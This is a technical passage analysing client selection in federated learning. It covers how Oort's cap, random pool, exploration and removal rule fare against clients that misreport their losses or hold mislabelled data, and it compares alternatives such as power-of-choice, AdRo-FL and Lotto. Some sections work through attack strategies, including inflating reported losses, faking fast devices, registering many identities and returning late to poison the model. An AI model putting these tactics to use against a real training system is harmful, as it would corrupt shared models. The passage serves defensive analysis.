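This works because the algorithms average all past rewards. Suppose the best option has an average reward of 10, a worse one has an average of 8, and the worse one has a total inflation budget of 100. After the worse option has been chosen $n$ times, inflation has added at most $100/n$ to its average. Once $n$ passes 50, this is less than the gap of 2 and the option looks worse again. The theorem for UCB also allows for random variation in the rewards. If their standard deviation is 1, it limits the worse option to about 190 of 10,000 choices on average. In simulations with these rewards and a third option that averaged 5, Feng and colleagues found that regret rose roughly in proportion to the budget.

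They also consider rewards with a ceiling, such as ratings that stop at five stars, which is the closest parallel to Oort's cap. An option then can't spend its whole budget at once, so it raises its reward to the ceiling each time it is chosen until the budget runs out. The ceiling reduces the decision-maker's regret very little, by at most a term that grows only with $\ln T$. In their model, the limit on the budget protects the decision-maker, and the ceiling mostly spreads the spending over more choices.

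A client that reports a false loss has no such budget, because inventing a number takes no effort. If it adds 200 to its utility every time it trains, its total inflation grows in proportion to the number of rounds it trains in. $B$ can then grow as fast as $T$, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the wasted share will shrink.

Other assumptions of the theorem also fail. Oort keeps each client's latest utility instead of an average over all its reports, so earlier honest reports do not reduce the effect of a false one. The theorem assumes that each option's true average reward is fixed, whereas a client's loss falls as the model learns. It also assumes that an option can change only its own reward, but a false report in FedScale can raise the scores of late clients. Even an honest utility does not exactly match the reward the server wants, so a perfect bandit algorithm would keep choosing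 a client with mislabelled photos.

A cap could limit the total utility a client reports over the whole of training if the server also limited how often it chose each client. With a cap of 300 and at most ten selections, a client could report no more than 3,000 in total, however long training lasted. Oort's removal rule limits selections in this way for the places that Oort fills by utility.

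## How much does drawing participants at random help?

A cap can leave hundreds of clients tied for the top score. Oort chooses among clients with similar scores by drawing at random from a high-utility pool. To fill 80 places by utility, the server sets a cut-off at 0.95 times the 80th-highest utility. Every client above the cut-off enters the pool, and the server draws 80 of them with probability proportional to utility. If the 80th-highest utility is 200, the cut-off is 190, and at each draw a client with a utility of 400 has twice the chance of a client with 200. The 0.95 factor is unrelated to the 95th percentile at which Oort caps utilities.

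Lai and colleagues draw participants from a pool partly because scores go out of date, so the exact order of clients near the cut-off means little. They also argue that the pool is a defence, since with so many clients the server is much less likely to pick an outlier. This defence works only if the pool contains many honest clients.

Anyone implementing the pool should follow the paper's text rather than its pseudocode. The pseudocode sorts utilities in ascending order, so implementing it literally would base the cut-off on the 80th-lowest utility and admit almost every client.

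### The pool depends on the cap

Without a cap, drawing at random from the pool gives no protection when 100 of 10,000 scored clients misreport. If each of the 100 claims a utility of a million, the 80th-highest utility is a million and the cut-off is 950,000, which no honest client reaches. The pool then holds only the misreporting clients, so all 80 clients drawn to train are misreporting.

If only 50 clients misreport, the 80th-highest utility belongs to an honest client, so some honest clients enter the pool. Suppose that utility is 300 and 100 honest clients are above the cut-off of 285. Even when only one misreporting client has yet to be drawn, its utility is a million and the honest clients' utilities add up to at most about 30,000, so it has at least a 97% chance of getting the next place. In practice, all 50 get places. A uniform draw from the same pool of 150 would give them about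 27 of the 80.

Drawing clients in proportion to utility rewards bigger lies, unlike simply taking the highest scores. In Oort's uncapped draw, a client that claims a million is far more likely to be selected than one whose claim only just gets it into the pool.

Drawing from the pool works much better when utilities are capped. Suppose the cap is the 95th percentile, which is 300, and 100 misreporting clients and 400 honest ones tie at that value. The cut-off is again 285. If another 300 honest clients have utilities between 285 and 300, the pool holds 800 clients with nearly equal chances. The misreporting clients take about 10 of the 80 places, compared with 16 if the server drew only from the tied clients. Their over-selection factor among these places falls from 20 to about 12.5.

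The improvement depends on how many honest clients are just below the cap. If there are none, the misreporting clients still take 16 places. If the server lowered the cut-off from 95% to 80% of the 80th-highest utility, and this admitted another 1,200 honest clients, the misreporting clients would take only about four places. But the server would also choose more clients with lower utility.

Oort's speed penalty can cancel this improvement, because the server applies it after the cap. With the usual exponent of 2, an honest client at the cap drops out of the pool if it takes 3% longer than the preferred time. If half of the 700 honest clients drop out and all the misreporting clients are fast, the pool shrinks to 450 and the misreporting clients take about 18 places.

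### Places for newcomers

Oort reserves a share of each round's places, the exploration share, for clients it has never tried, so clients it has already scored cannot take them. This share falls from 0.9 to about 0.2 over roughly the first 75 rounds. With 100 places per round, newcomers take about 2,050 of the 3,000 places in the first 30 rounds. Even if misreporting clients win every place that the server fills by utility, they get fewer than a third of the 3,000.

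A client also can't inflate its utility until it has trained once. If 1% of clients misreport and the server tries newcomers in random order, it will have tried about 20 misreporting clients after 30 rounds and 35 after 75. It will take about 300 rounds to try 80 of them, enough to fill every utility place. Exploration therefore delays this worst case considerably, even without a cap.

Oort weakens this protection by favouring newcomers that appear fast, and a client may be able to appear fast by misstating its device model. If 100 misreporting clients all pass as the fastest devices and the server tries the fastest first, it will try them all within two rounds. Drawing newcomers uniformly at random would prevent this, but would make some early rounds slow.

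The protection ends when the server runs out of newcomers. With 100 places per round, that would happen after about 620 rounds for the 14,477 clients in the OpenImage tests, but after only about 43 for the 2,618 in the speech tests. Oort's pseudocode does not specify who gets the reserved places after that. If the server also fills them by utility, misreporting clients can compete for all 100 places.

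Exploration also helps anyone who can register many fake clients. If fake clients make up 10% of the newcomers, they get about 10% of the reserved places without having to report a false loss.

### Does tolerance to noise extend to lies?

Lai and colleagues argue that Oort can tolerate the random noise that clients add to their reports for privacy. They rank every possible group of $K$ participants by total utility. If every client's noise comes from the same distribution, it adds the same amount to each group's total on average. The group with the highest true total therefore still has the highest expected total, so the server remains more likely to choose groups with high utility.

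When the noise is large, a client with higher true utility may be only slightly more likely to report a higher number. Suppose one client has a true utility of 120 and another has 100. If both add noise with a standard deviation of 500, the first reports the higher number only about 51% of the time.

The argument also fails if only some clients inflate their reports, because their inflation doesn't cancel out of the comparison the way noise that is the same for everyone does. If the second client adds 200 to its utility and the first adds nothing, the second's expected report is 300 and the first's is 120, which reverses their order.

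Honest clients can break the assumption too, because they can add different amounts of noise. Suppose two clients have a true utility of 100 and the cut-off is 300. One adds noise with a standard deviation of 50 and exceeds the cut-off about three times in 100,000. The other wants more privacy, uses a standard deviation of 1,000, and exceeds it 42% of the time. The noise averages zero for both, but the second client is chosen far more often. Lai and colleagues gave every client the same noise distribution, so their experiment tested neither case.

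### A pool of fixed size

False reports can shrink Oort's pool until it contains no honest clients. A server can prevent this by fixing the pool's size in advance and ignoring scores within it. Suppose it ranks $N$ clients, keeps the top share $q$, and draws $K$ participants uniformly from those $qN$ clients. No client's chance of selection can then exceed $K/(qN)$, compared with $K/N$ under random selection, so

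$$F\le\frac{K/(qN)}{K/N}=\frac{1}{q}.$$

This bound holds no matter how many clients misreport or what losses they report. If the server keeps the top 80%, the over-selection factor cannot exceed 1.25 on average. In the example with 10,000 clients, the pool holds 8,000, and the 100 that misreport get one of the 80 places on average. They would get five or more in only about one round in 300. But a large group can still have a lot of influence. If 40% of clients misreport, they can take half of the places.

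*AdRo-FL* (Hossain, Aljoby and colleagues, 2025) excludes clients that cannot send their update by a deadline, ranks the rest by a combination of loss, gradient norm and share of the data, and uses the top 80% as its pool. The limit of 1.25 therefore applies only among clients that meet the deadline. If half of all clients miss it, a group of fast clients can reach a factor of 2.5 relative to the whole population.

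AdRo-FL is designed to protect clients from a dishonest server. Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the participants' updates, but the server could fill a round with clients it controls and one honest client, then subtract its own clients' updates to recover the honest client's update. To prevent this, each client signs its utility, and the server publishes the ranked list for clients to check. Each client in the top 80% then uses a verifiable random function, which combines its private key with a shared input to produce a random-looking number and a proof that others can check. The client takes part if its number is below a threshold.

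*Lotto* (Jiang, Ye et al., 2024) defends against the same attack. The server excludes a set share of clients with the lowest utility, and the rest use verifiable random functions to decide who takes part. The analysis assumes that the server excludes only honest clients. If 5% of clients are dishonest, excluding up to 75% of all clients keeps the dishonest share of the pool at or below 20%. This is the same bound with $q=0.25$.

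Lotto's random draw can raise the dishonest share by a further factor of up to about 1.3. The number of clients that win the draw varies, so the system aims for 30% more than it needs and the server discards the extras. A dishonest server could discard only honest clients. Even so, dishonest clients are very unlikely to get far more than their proportional share of places. Jiang and colleagues estimate that if 1,000 of 200,000 clients are dishonest, the chance that they take more than 5% of 200 places is about one in eight million.

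The $1/q$ bound holds whatever clients report, so it also applies when the server is honest and clients misreport. It also limits clients that improve their real speed or data to get chosen more often, which a check for false reports would miss. An honest server can use an ordinary random number generator and discard any extra clients at random, so Lotto's additional factor of 1.3 does not apply.

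The signatures in AdRo-FL prove who sent a utility and that nobody has altered it since, but they do not help an honest server detect false reports, because a client can sign a false utility. Hossain and colleagues criticise Lotto because clients cannot check how the server built the pool, but this matters only if the server is dishonest. Neither pool filters out clients with mislabelled data, because these clients usually have high losses and both systems exclude clients with low utility.

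### Ranking only a few random candidates

*Client Selection in Federated Learning* (Cho, Wang and Joshi, 2020) proposed power-of-choice, which reverses the order by drawing clients at random before ranking them. The server draws $d$ candidates, each with a probability proportional to its share of the data, and sends them the current model. The $m$ candidates that report the highest losses on it then train. Setting $d=m$ gives random selection, and making every client a candidate gives pure ranking by loss.

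A false loss can help a client only in rounds when it is a candidate. If $N$ clients hold equal amounts of data, each has a $d/N$ chance of becoming one, compared with an $m/N$ chance of being a participant under random selection. The over-selection factor therefore cannot exceed

$$\frac{d/N}{m/N}=\frac{d}{m}.$$

With 80 places and 160 candidates, the limit is 2. On average, 1.6 of the 100 misreporting clients are candidates, and if they report enormous losses, they all get places. With 800 candidates, the limit is 10, and such clients take an average of 8 places.

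The bound is weaker if clients can overstate how much data they hold. If the 100 misreporting clients each claim ten times their real sample count, the expected number of them among the 160 candidates rises from 1.6 to about 15. A server that uses power-of-choice therefore needs to limit declared sample counts or draw candidates uniformly.

Power-of-choice limits over-selection to a factor of 2 when it keeps the top 80 of 160 random candidates. AdRo-FL has the same limit when it draws 80 participants from the top half of all clients. But power-of-choice needs only 160 reports per round, all measured on the current model, while AdRo-FL needs one from every client that meets the deadline. AdRo-FL clients also compute their reports after local training, so many of them train in a round without being used.

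The table shows these methods applied to the same 10,000 clients and 80 places. It includes the 20 clients with rare, correctly labelled kingfisher photos, whose scores are the highest among honest clients.

| Selection method | Limit on over-selection factor | Places for the 100 misreporting clients | Places for the 20 kingfisher clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oort's pool, no cap | None useful | 80 | 0 |
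| Oort's pool, capped, with 300 clients just below the cap | Depends on the scores | 10 | 2 |
| Power-of-choice, 800 candidates | 10 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Power-of-choice, 160 candidates | 2 | 1.6 | 0.32 |
| Uniform draw from the top 80% | 1.25 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Uniform random selection | 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

In every row except the first, the misreporting clients get five times as many places as the kingfisher clients, because there are five times as many of them. Making the selection more random moves places from both groups to ordinary clients.

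### The cost in training speed

Cho, Wang and Joshi (2022), in *Towards Understanding Biased Client Selection in Federated Learning*, analyse what a server gains and loses by favouring high losses. They start from each client's excess loss, which is its current loss minus the lowest loss that any model could reach on its data. The selection skew $\rho$ is the average excess loss of the selected clients divided by the average for all clients, weighted by data. After $T$ training steps, the expected error of the shared model is at most

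$$\frac{1}{T+\gamma}\left(\frac{A}{\bar\rho}+B\right)+C\left(\frac{\tilde\rho}{\bar\rho}-1\right).$$

Here $\bar\rho$ is the skew's lowest possible value, and $\tilde\rho$ is its highest possible value when measured at the best shared model. The other letters are constants that do not depend on how the server selects clients, and $C$ grows with the differences between clients' data. Under random selection, $\bar\rho$ and $\tilde\rho$ both equal 1 and the last term disappears. If $\bar\rho=2$ and $\tilde\rho=3$, the term with $A$ halves, so the bound falls faster at first, but an error of up to $C/2$ can remain however long training lasts. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which has a single lowest point. The losses of neural networks are generally not strongly convex.

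Misleading loss reports reduce the gain in speed, because the skew depends on true excess losses. A client that falsely claims a high loss can take the place of one whose excess loss is truly high, which lowers the skew. Mislabelled data can have a similar effect. If no model can fit a client's labels well, much of its loss is unavoidable, so a high reported loss doesn't mean a high excess loss.

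In experiments by Cho and colleagues, power-of-choice converged up to three times faster than random selection and reached up to 10% higher test accuracy. It was still twice as fast with a third as many participants per round. The method adds some work because the server must send the model to all $d$ candidates and wait for their losses. One variant avoids this by using the loss each client reported when it last trained and treating the loss of an untried client as infinite. The $d/m$ bound still holds because the server still draws the candidates at random.

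Drawing at random from a large pool can also preserve much of the benefit of guided selection. Jiang and colleagues tested Lotto with 700 clients and 70 places per round, on handwritten characters, OpenImage and Reddit. It reached the target accuracy (prediction quality for Reddit) 2.1, 3.0 and 1.6 times faster than random selection from all clients. It matched Oort on OpenImage and was about 1.1 times faster on the other two. The server excluded any client in the bottom 20% for either speed or data quality. At most about 5% of clients were in both groups, so this removed 35% to 40% of all clients. If the server is honest, a remaining client can therefore be selected at most about 1.5 to 1.7 times as often as it would be if the server drew from all clients.

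These results seem to conflict with the test by Lai and colleagues in which Oort lost nearly all its advantage when every client trained about equally often. One likely reason is that some simulated clients in the Lotto tests were much slower than the rest, so excluding the slowest could shorten rounds considerably. Oort also had less room to be selective, since it had to use 10% of the clients in each round, compared with less than 1% in its own OpenImage tests. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method works best when most clients are good and only a few are bad. If the model depends on a few clients with rare data, random selection from the top 80% of clients can choose them only 1.25 times as often as random selection from all clients.

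AdRo-FL's results are harder to attribute to its pool. Hossain and colleagues report that it reached a target accuracy up to 1.85 times faster than random selection and Oort. But AdRo-FL also compresses updates and enforces a deadline, both of which can save time.

A server can also change the amount of randomness during training. Cho and colleagues propose starting with a large $d$ to speed up early training, then gradually reducing it to $m$ to remove the lasting error. The reduction also lowers the limit on over-selection towards 1. Oort instead reduces randomness over time, so it relies more on reported loss late in training, when bad data and false reports stand out most.

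## What is gained and lost by removing clients after repeated selection?

Capping utilities and drawing clients from a pool make a misreporting client less likely to be selected in each round, but it can still be selected many times over hundreds of rounds. Oort's third defence limits the total number of selections. In the experiments by Lai and colleagues, the server stopped choosing a client by utility once it had selected that client more than 10 times, so a client could train at most 11 times.

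Removal is effectively permanent, because a removed client could return only through the exploration places, and in Oort's pseudocode the server gives those only to clients it has never tried.

### A ceiling on the total

Suppose a job has 10,000 clients, 100 of which misreport, and runs for 500 rounds with 100 places each, or 50,000 places in all. If the misreporting clients filled all 80 utility places in every round, they would take 40,000. With the removal rule, they get at most 1,100, or 2.2%. They are 1% of clients, so their over-selection factor for the whole job is at most 2.2. Jiang and colleagues, who designed Lotto, consider it ideal for dishonest clients' share of participants to match their share of all clients. The rule still allows about twice that share.

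More generally, if each of $N$ clients can train at most $L$ times in a job of $R$ rounds with $K$ places each, then

$$F\le\frac{L}{KR/N}.$$

The denominator is the number of times the average client trains, which is five in this example. The bound holds whatever clients report, whereas a percentile cap fails when more than a certain share of them lie. But the bound is much weaker for short jobs. If the server stops after 100 rounds because the model has reached its target accuracy, the average client has trained once. A group that the server tried early could then have taken 1,100 of 10,000 places, a factor of 11.

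If 20% of clients have mislabelled data and the server keeps choosing them for their high losses, they can still take 44% of the 50,000 places before the rule removes the last of them.

### How quickly a group can use its places

The rule limits how many times a client can be selected, but not how quickly it reaches that limit. In the earlier example without a cap, the 100 misreporting clients fill 80 places a round, so they use up their 1,100 selections in about 14 rounds. With the cap and the pool, they fill about 10 places a round and take about 110 rounds. Both round counts are slightly too high, because each client uses its first selection in an exploration place.

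The pace matters most if the group sends malicious updates. If the server averages updates equally, a group that supplies 80% of them could almost replace the model, while at 10% the honest updates outweigh the group's in every round. Honest clients may be able to repair the damage from an early burst, but a short job may end before they do. If the group trains honestly on good data, the main drawback of a burst is that 14 rounds are spent mostly on the data of 100 clients.

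Exploration makes a burst harder to arrange. Late in training, the server tries about 20 new clients a round, so it finds a misreporting client about once every five rounds. Each one takes a utility place in each of the next 10 rounds before the server removes it, so only about two are active at a time. Early in training, when most places go to newcomers, misreporting clients hold more places, peaking at about nine of the 100 around round 11.

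A group can avoid this by posing as the fastest devices, so that the server tries all 100 members in the first two rounds. They would then take every place assigned by utility until about round 32, and about a third of all places up to that point. A cap at the 95th percentile would hardly help, because the group would make up more than 5% of scored clients until about round 30. The removal rule would end this run of selections soon afterwards.

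Members could also report a high loss when first selected, go offline, and return together near the end of training. Their stored scores would still be high, and an attack that late would leave honest clients little time to repair the model.

### The most useful clients leave first

The server counts how often it has selected each client, regardless of why. Lai and colleagues intend the rule to remove clients that participate unusually often, but guided selection also produces such clients when it works correctly.

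Suppose nobody misreports, the server uses no cap, and the 20 clients with kingfisher photos have the highest scores. The server selects all 20 in each of the first 11 rounds, then removes them. By then they have trained 220 times in total, more than twice the 100 expected under random selection over the whole job. But the model trains on no kingfisher photos for the rest of the job and may gradually lose what it has learned about them. With a cap at the 95th percentile, these clients get about three places a round and last about 69 rounds, so the cap also spreads out training on rare data.

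Clients that are both fast and useful score highest, so the server uses them up first. Later rounds may therefore be slower.

Removing clients after repeated selection can also help when every client is honest. In *State of the Union*, Su, Li and Li compared selection methods with 1,000 clients, of which 100 were selected per round. They observed that selecting by utility can concentrate training on a few clients, and warn that this may leave out much of the population's data and increase overfitting. Yet concentration sometimes sped up training. When they divided CIFAR-10 very unevenly between clients, Oort reached 70% accuracy in 1,228 simulated seconds, against 1,640 for random selection. A strict removal limit could do the most harm in such cases, because a few clients may hold data that the model needs throughout training.

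### Running out of clients

Small deployments can run out of clients. If each client can be selected 11 times, 30 hospitals filling 10 places per round would all be removed after about 33 rounds. Even the 2,618 clients in Oort's speech dataset could fill 100 places per round for only about 288 rounds.

Plato has its own version of Oort, with a default limit of 10 selections per client. Its documentation warns that if each round uses a large share of the clients, such as two in five, the server removes most of them and has too few left to choose from. At that ratio, the average client reaches 11 selections after about 28 rounds. An operator can raise the limit for longer jobs or cap the share of clients the server may remove, but either change lets misreporting clients train more often.

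FedScale's client manager leaves the removal of frequently selected clients to a separate Oort selector, which receives its settings from the manager. An operator who relies on removal should check whether those settings turn it on and how many clients they allow it to remove. If FedScale needs at least as many clients as are online, it bypasses the selector and selects them all. This keeps training going when few clients are available, but it also lets removed clients back in.

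### New identities

A client can avoid removal by registering again under a new ID. FedScale tracks clients only by ID, and its registration code does not check whether the same device or person has used another one. The returning client has no selections on record, so it can again take a place reserved for newcomers.

One participant would need at least 46 identities to train in all 500 rounds. It could not use a new identity immediately, because the server must first select that identity for an exploration place. If 5,000 clients are untried and the server draws 20 of them at random per round, a new identity waits about 125 rounds on average. The participant can shorten the wait by claiming to have a fast device, or it can register many identities in advance. With 1,000 identities, it could take up to 11,000 of the 50,000 places, or 22%.

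The limit therefore works only where new identities are hard to get. A group of hospitals can register each member by contract, but an app that anyone can install has no such check. The operator could tie each installation to a device or account, but this would let the server track a user's participation over time, which reduces privacy.

### Suspending clients for a set number of rounds

A server can also suspend a client temporarily after each selection. *FairEquityFL* (2025), a selection method for networks of connected vehicles, sets a lifetime maximum on each client's selections and a minimum gap between them. If the gap is 50 rounds, a client selected in round 100 cannot return before round 150. The method also gives priority to clients that have waited a long time, unless they have reached the lifetime maximum. Its aim is to share participation fairly and avoid a biased model, but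 the gap also limits how much a client can gain by reporting a false loss.

With a gap of $g$ rounds, each client trains at most once in any $g$ consecutive rounds, so the over-selection factor over those rounds cannot exceed $N/(Kg)$. In the example, this limit is 2 for a gap of 50. The table compares a gap of 50 rounds, without a lifetime maximum, with Oort's removal rule. The comparison is for a server that has tried every client and uses no cap.

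| Rule over 500 rounds | Most selections for the 100 misreporting clients | Selections for the 20 kingfisher clients | When the kingfisher clients train |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 40,000 | 0 | Never |
| Removal after more than 10 selections | 1,100 | 220 | In one early burst |
| Gap of 50 rounds | 1,000 | 200 | About every 50 rounds |
| Uniform random selection | About 500 | About 100 | At random throughout |

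The gap limits misreporting clients about as tightly as removal does, but the model keeps training on kingfishers until the end. The gap also cannot permanently exhaust a small group of clients. Thirty hospitals with 10 places per round could train indefinitely with a gap of up to three rounds, although at three they would take turns and their losses would no longer affect selection.

A gap alone does not prevent the 100 misreporting clients from being selected in short bursts. They could fill all 80 utility places in one round, take 20 in the next, and return 50 rounds later, so the server still needs a cap. The gap also never removes them permanently, so each could train 100 times in a job with 5,000 rounds. A server could reserve longer suspensions for clients whose loss reports look suspicious, but it would need a way to check those reports.

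### Lowering the priority of heavily used clients

Oort also has an optional fairness term, which makes frequently used clients less likely to be selected without excluding them. The server replaces each client's utility with

$$(1-f)\times\mathrm{Util}(i)+f\times\mathrm{fairness}(i),$$

where $\mathrm{fairness}(i)$ is the usage of the most-used client minus the usage of client $i$. If the most-used client has trained 10 times and another has trained 4 times, their fairness values are 0 and 6. The setting $f$ runs from 0, which leaves Oort unchanged, to 1, which ranks clients only by how little the server has used them.

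Oort lost nearly all its advantage in the earlier test, where $f=1$ and every client trained about equally often. Lai and colleagues also tried intermediate settings. The variance in the last column measures how unevenly the clients took part.

| Selection | Hours to target accuracy | Final accuracy | Variance in rounds per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oort, $f=0$ | 5.8 | 64.2% | 6.52 |
| Oort, $f=0.25$ | 6.1 | 62.4% | 5.1 |
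| Oort, $f=0.5$ | 13.1 | 59.7% | 2.03 |
| Oort, $f=0.75$ | 25.4 | 58.6% | 0.65 |
| Oort, $f=1$ | 30.1 | 57.2% | 0.31 |
| Random | 36.3 | 57.3% | 0.39 |

Raising $f$ to 0.25 reduces the variance by about a fifth and adds only 5% to the training time, but it lowers accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. At 0.5, the variance falls by more than two-thirds, but training takes more than twice as long and accuracy drops by 4.5 points. Oort is still nearly three times as fast as random selection at that setting, and somewhat faster even at $f=1$, which Lai and colleagues attribute to its preference for fast clients at the beginning.

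This test had no misreporting clients, so it measures how much the fairness term hurts training but not how well the term protects the server. It also does not measure how much removing clients hurts training, because the experiments used a limit of 10 selections as a standard setting and Lai and colleagues report no run without it.

The fairness term offers little protection unless the server also caps utilities. If a client reports a utility of a million and fairness values are around 10, the false report decides the ranking at any setting below 1. Now suppose the server caps utilities and puts both terms on a scale from 0 to 1. A misreporting client at the cap that is also the most-used client scores $1-f$. An honest client that has hardly trained, with utility $u$, scores about $(1-f)u+f$, so it ranks higher if

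$$u>\frac{1-2f}{1-f}.$$

At $f=0.5$, almost any such honest client ranks higher. At $f=0.25$, only those with a utility above two-thirds of the cap do, so this setting, which reduces speed only slightly, also does much less to hold back a client that misreports.

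## What have experiments shown?

Few experiments have tested Oort with corrupted clients, and their results conflict. In the tests that Lai and colleagues published with Oort, it still outperformed random selection. Wilhelm, Yilmaz and Kao (2026), in *Noise-aware Client Selection for carbon-efficient Federated Learning via Gradient Norm Thresholding*, found that Oort favoured clients with noisy images and lost accuracy.

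### Oort with wrong labels and noisy reports

Lai and colleagues trained ShuffleNet on OpenImage, where 14,477 clients hold about 1.7 million photos, and replaced correct labels with randomly chosen wrong ones. They changed either every label on some clients or some labels on every client. They report that Oort beat random selection at every level of corruption in both cases, but they give the accuracies only in graphs. Zhu and colleagues class Oort among methods that assume clean data, which overlooks this test.

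With clean data, Oort's final accuracy was almost seven points higher than random selection's, so with corrupted clients it could lose several more points than random selection and still finish ahead. A lead in accuracy also doesn't show that the defences kept corrupted clients out. Showing that would require a count of how often the server selected them, which Lai and colleagues do not report.

The version with label errors on every client hardly tests the defences, because no group of clients is worse than the rest. It mainly makes the scores more alike. Suppose two clients hold 100 samples each, and one has a loss of 0.1 per sample while the other has a loss of 2. With clean labels, they score 10 and 200. If 20 labels on each client are wrong and each wrong label has a loss of 6.9, they score about 309 and 357. The server still ranks them correctly, but the higher score is only 16% above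 the lower one instead of 20 times as high.

Lai and colleagues tested Oort with noisy utility reports while training MobileNet and ShuffleNet. Oort still did better than random selection, in both rounds and time, even when the noise had a standard deviation five times the average true utility. Reports that noisy contain little information: if true utilities average 100 with a standard deviation of 100, the noise accounts for about 96% of the variation in the reports. Part of Oort's remaining advantage in time probably came from the speed penalty, which the noise does not affect.

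Noise also distorts selection less persistently than lying does. If all clients have the same true utility, one whose noise puts it in the top 5% has only a one in 20 chance of being there again after its next report, while a client that lies can stay there indefinitely.

Neither experiment includes a client that deliberately inflates the loss it reports, although Lai and colleagues cite such clients as a reason for the defences. They ran Oort without its speed penalty and without the rule that lengthens the preferred round time, but they report no run without the cap, the pool or the removal rule.

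### Thirty clients, six with noisy images

Wilhelm and colleagues study how to train models in data centres while limiting carbon emissions. They simulated 30 clients, each in a different US energy region, and selected 10 per round to train a small image classifier on CIFAR-10. They made six clients' images noisy by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to pixel values between 0 and 1, then clipping the results to that range. This noise is heavy enough to turn about 62% of the values in a mid-grey area into 0 or 1.

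Wilhelm and colleagues used only the data factor of Oort's utility, without the speed penalty. The noise raised the training loss of the six clients, so Oort consistently favoured them, and its accuracy suffered. Random selection did not favour the noisy clients, but it still chose them often enough to disrupt training. The selection counts and accuracies appear only in graphs.

With 10 places per round, all six noisy clients could train every time. They would then hold 60% of the places, an over-selection factor of 3, which is the highest possible in this experiment. An undefended server with 10,000 clients could reach a factor of 100, but a factor of 3 would still give the noisy clients most of the weight in the model.

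### A filter based on gradient norms

Wilhelm and colleagues add one probing round at the start of training to find the noisy clients. Every client computes the gradient norm of each sample and reports the ideal score that Oort approximates with losses. The server keeps the clients that score at least $c$ times the maximum and excludes the others from the rest of training. With $c=0.5$ and a top score of 100, a client needs at least 50 to stay.

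With the filter, both Oort and random selection learned faster and more steadily and reached a higher final accuracy. The probing round requires extra computation, but the filtered versions reached their best accuracy earlier, which can reduce the number of training rounds needed. Wilhelm and colleagues also tested larger models on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 categories, again with six noisy clients out of 30. In these runs they combined the filter with limits on carbon emissions, and the filter again made training more robust. A value of $c=0.5$ worked well in their experiments, but they say that choosing $c$ in practice would require testing it on a small, representative set of data.

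The filter excludes clients with small gradients, but bad data can produce large ones once the model has learned something. For cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the model's output scores is $p-y$, where $p$ lists the predicted probabilities and $y$ is 1 for the sample's label and 0 for every other category. An untrained model that gives each of ten categories a probability of 0.1 produces a gradient of size 0.95 whatever the label is, so a wrong label does not stand out. After training, a confident prediction that contradicts the label produces a gradient of nearly 1.41, while a correct prediction with a probability of 0.9 produces about 0.1.

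This covers only one part of the full gradient, but it suggests that the filter would miss clients with mislabelled data at the start of training. If the server applied the filter later, it might keep those clients and exclude clients with good data. Wilhelm and colleagues tested the filter only on noisy images and only at the start of training.

The filter can also exclude good clients for having little data, because the score grows with the number of samples. If one client has 1,000 samples and another has 400 with gradients of the same size, the second scores 40% of the maximum and the filter excludes it.

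A single false report can do much more damage. Suppose 29 honest clients score between 60 and 100, and all pass. If the thirtieth reports a score of a million, the threshold rises to 500,000 and the server excludes every honest client for the rest of training. Setting the threshold at half the median instead would prevent this, since one report barely moves the median. But a client with noisy data could still pass by reporting a typical score.

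### Why the results differ

The two experiments differ in almost every setting.

| | Lai and colleagues | Wilhelm and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 14,477 | 30 |
| Participants per round | 100 | 10 |
| Type of corruption | Random wrong labels | Heavy noise in images |
| Share of clients corrupted | Several levels, or all clients partly | 20% |
| Speed penalty | Yes | No |
| Removal rule | After more than 10 selections | Not stated |
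| Result for Oort | Ahead of random selection | Favoured noisy clients and lost accuracy |

These settings suggest several explanations, but neither team ran the comparisons that would confirm them.

Oort's cap could not have protected the 30-client system, because 20% of the clients were noisy and a cap at the 95th percentile fails at 5%. With 30 scores, such a cap lowers just the highest one. Wilhelm and colleagues do not state whether their version of Oort used a cap.

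Oort's removal rule cannot have run with its usual limit throughout Wilhelm and colleagues' experiment. Their carbon data cover 100 rounds of training, and with 30 clients and 10 places per round, that limit would have removed every client after about 33 rounds. The rule was probably off or had a higher limit. Wilhelm and colleagues call it optional and point out that Oort keeps favouring noisy clients until the rule removes them.

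Drawing participants from a pool would have helped somewhat. If the six noisy clients had a utility of 300 and the other 24 had 100, the pool would contain all 30. A draw in proportion to utility would give the noisy clients about 3.6 of the 10 places, compared with six if the server took the highest scores. Exploration would have hardly helped, because a server that starts with nine newcomers per round tries all 30 clients in about four rounds.

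Population size does not fully explain the difference, however. Suppose 20% of the 14,477 OpenImage clients had only wrong labels and always ranked above everyone else. With the removal rule but no cap, they could fill every utility place until about round 150 and about 44 of the 100 places per round after that. If Oort kept its lead at that level of corruption, the corrupted clients probably either ranked lower than assumed here or did little harm when selected.

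Clients with wrong labels probably rank lower on OpenImage, where clients hold very different amounts of data, which also affects their scores. A client with 50 wrong labels and a loss of 7 on each scores 350, while an honest client with 200 photos and a loss of 2 on each scores 400. Honest clients' losses were probably high too, since even the best ShuffleNet model in the clean-data test misclassified more than a third of the test images.

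In the experiment by Wilhelm and colleagues, noise probably accounted for most of the differences in loss. They divided the images among clients using a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter of 10. This distribution is a common way to give clients different mixes of categories, but at that value the mixes are quite similar. A category that makes up 10% of all images typically makes up 7% to 13% of a client's. The clean clients therefore differed little from one another, so selecting by loss offered the server little benefit and a large risk.

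The number of participants may matter too. If errors in different updates are independent, averaging 100 updates leaves about a third as much random error as averaging 10.

### Random and consistent errors

Wrong labels do much more harm when they are all wrong in the same way. In *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning*, Tsai, Yen and Chen (2026) compared three kinds of mislabelling on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used 100 clients with 200 samples each and selected 10 clients at random per round. In random mislabelling, each sample had a set chance of getting a random label. In sequential mislabelling, samples from category 1 got the label 2, those from category 2 got the label 3, and so on for a chosen number of categories. Cyclic mislabelling was similar, except that the last category in the sequence got the label 1.

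All three reduced accuracy, and sequential mislabelling did the most damage. When it affected seven of the ten categories, the model failed to learn. If every client mislabels its data this way, even a model that fits its training labels perfectly gets only the three unaffected categories right, for an accuracy of 30%.

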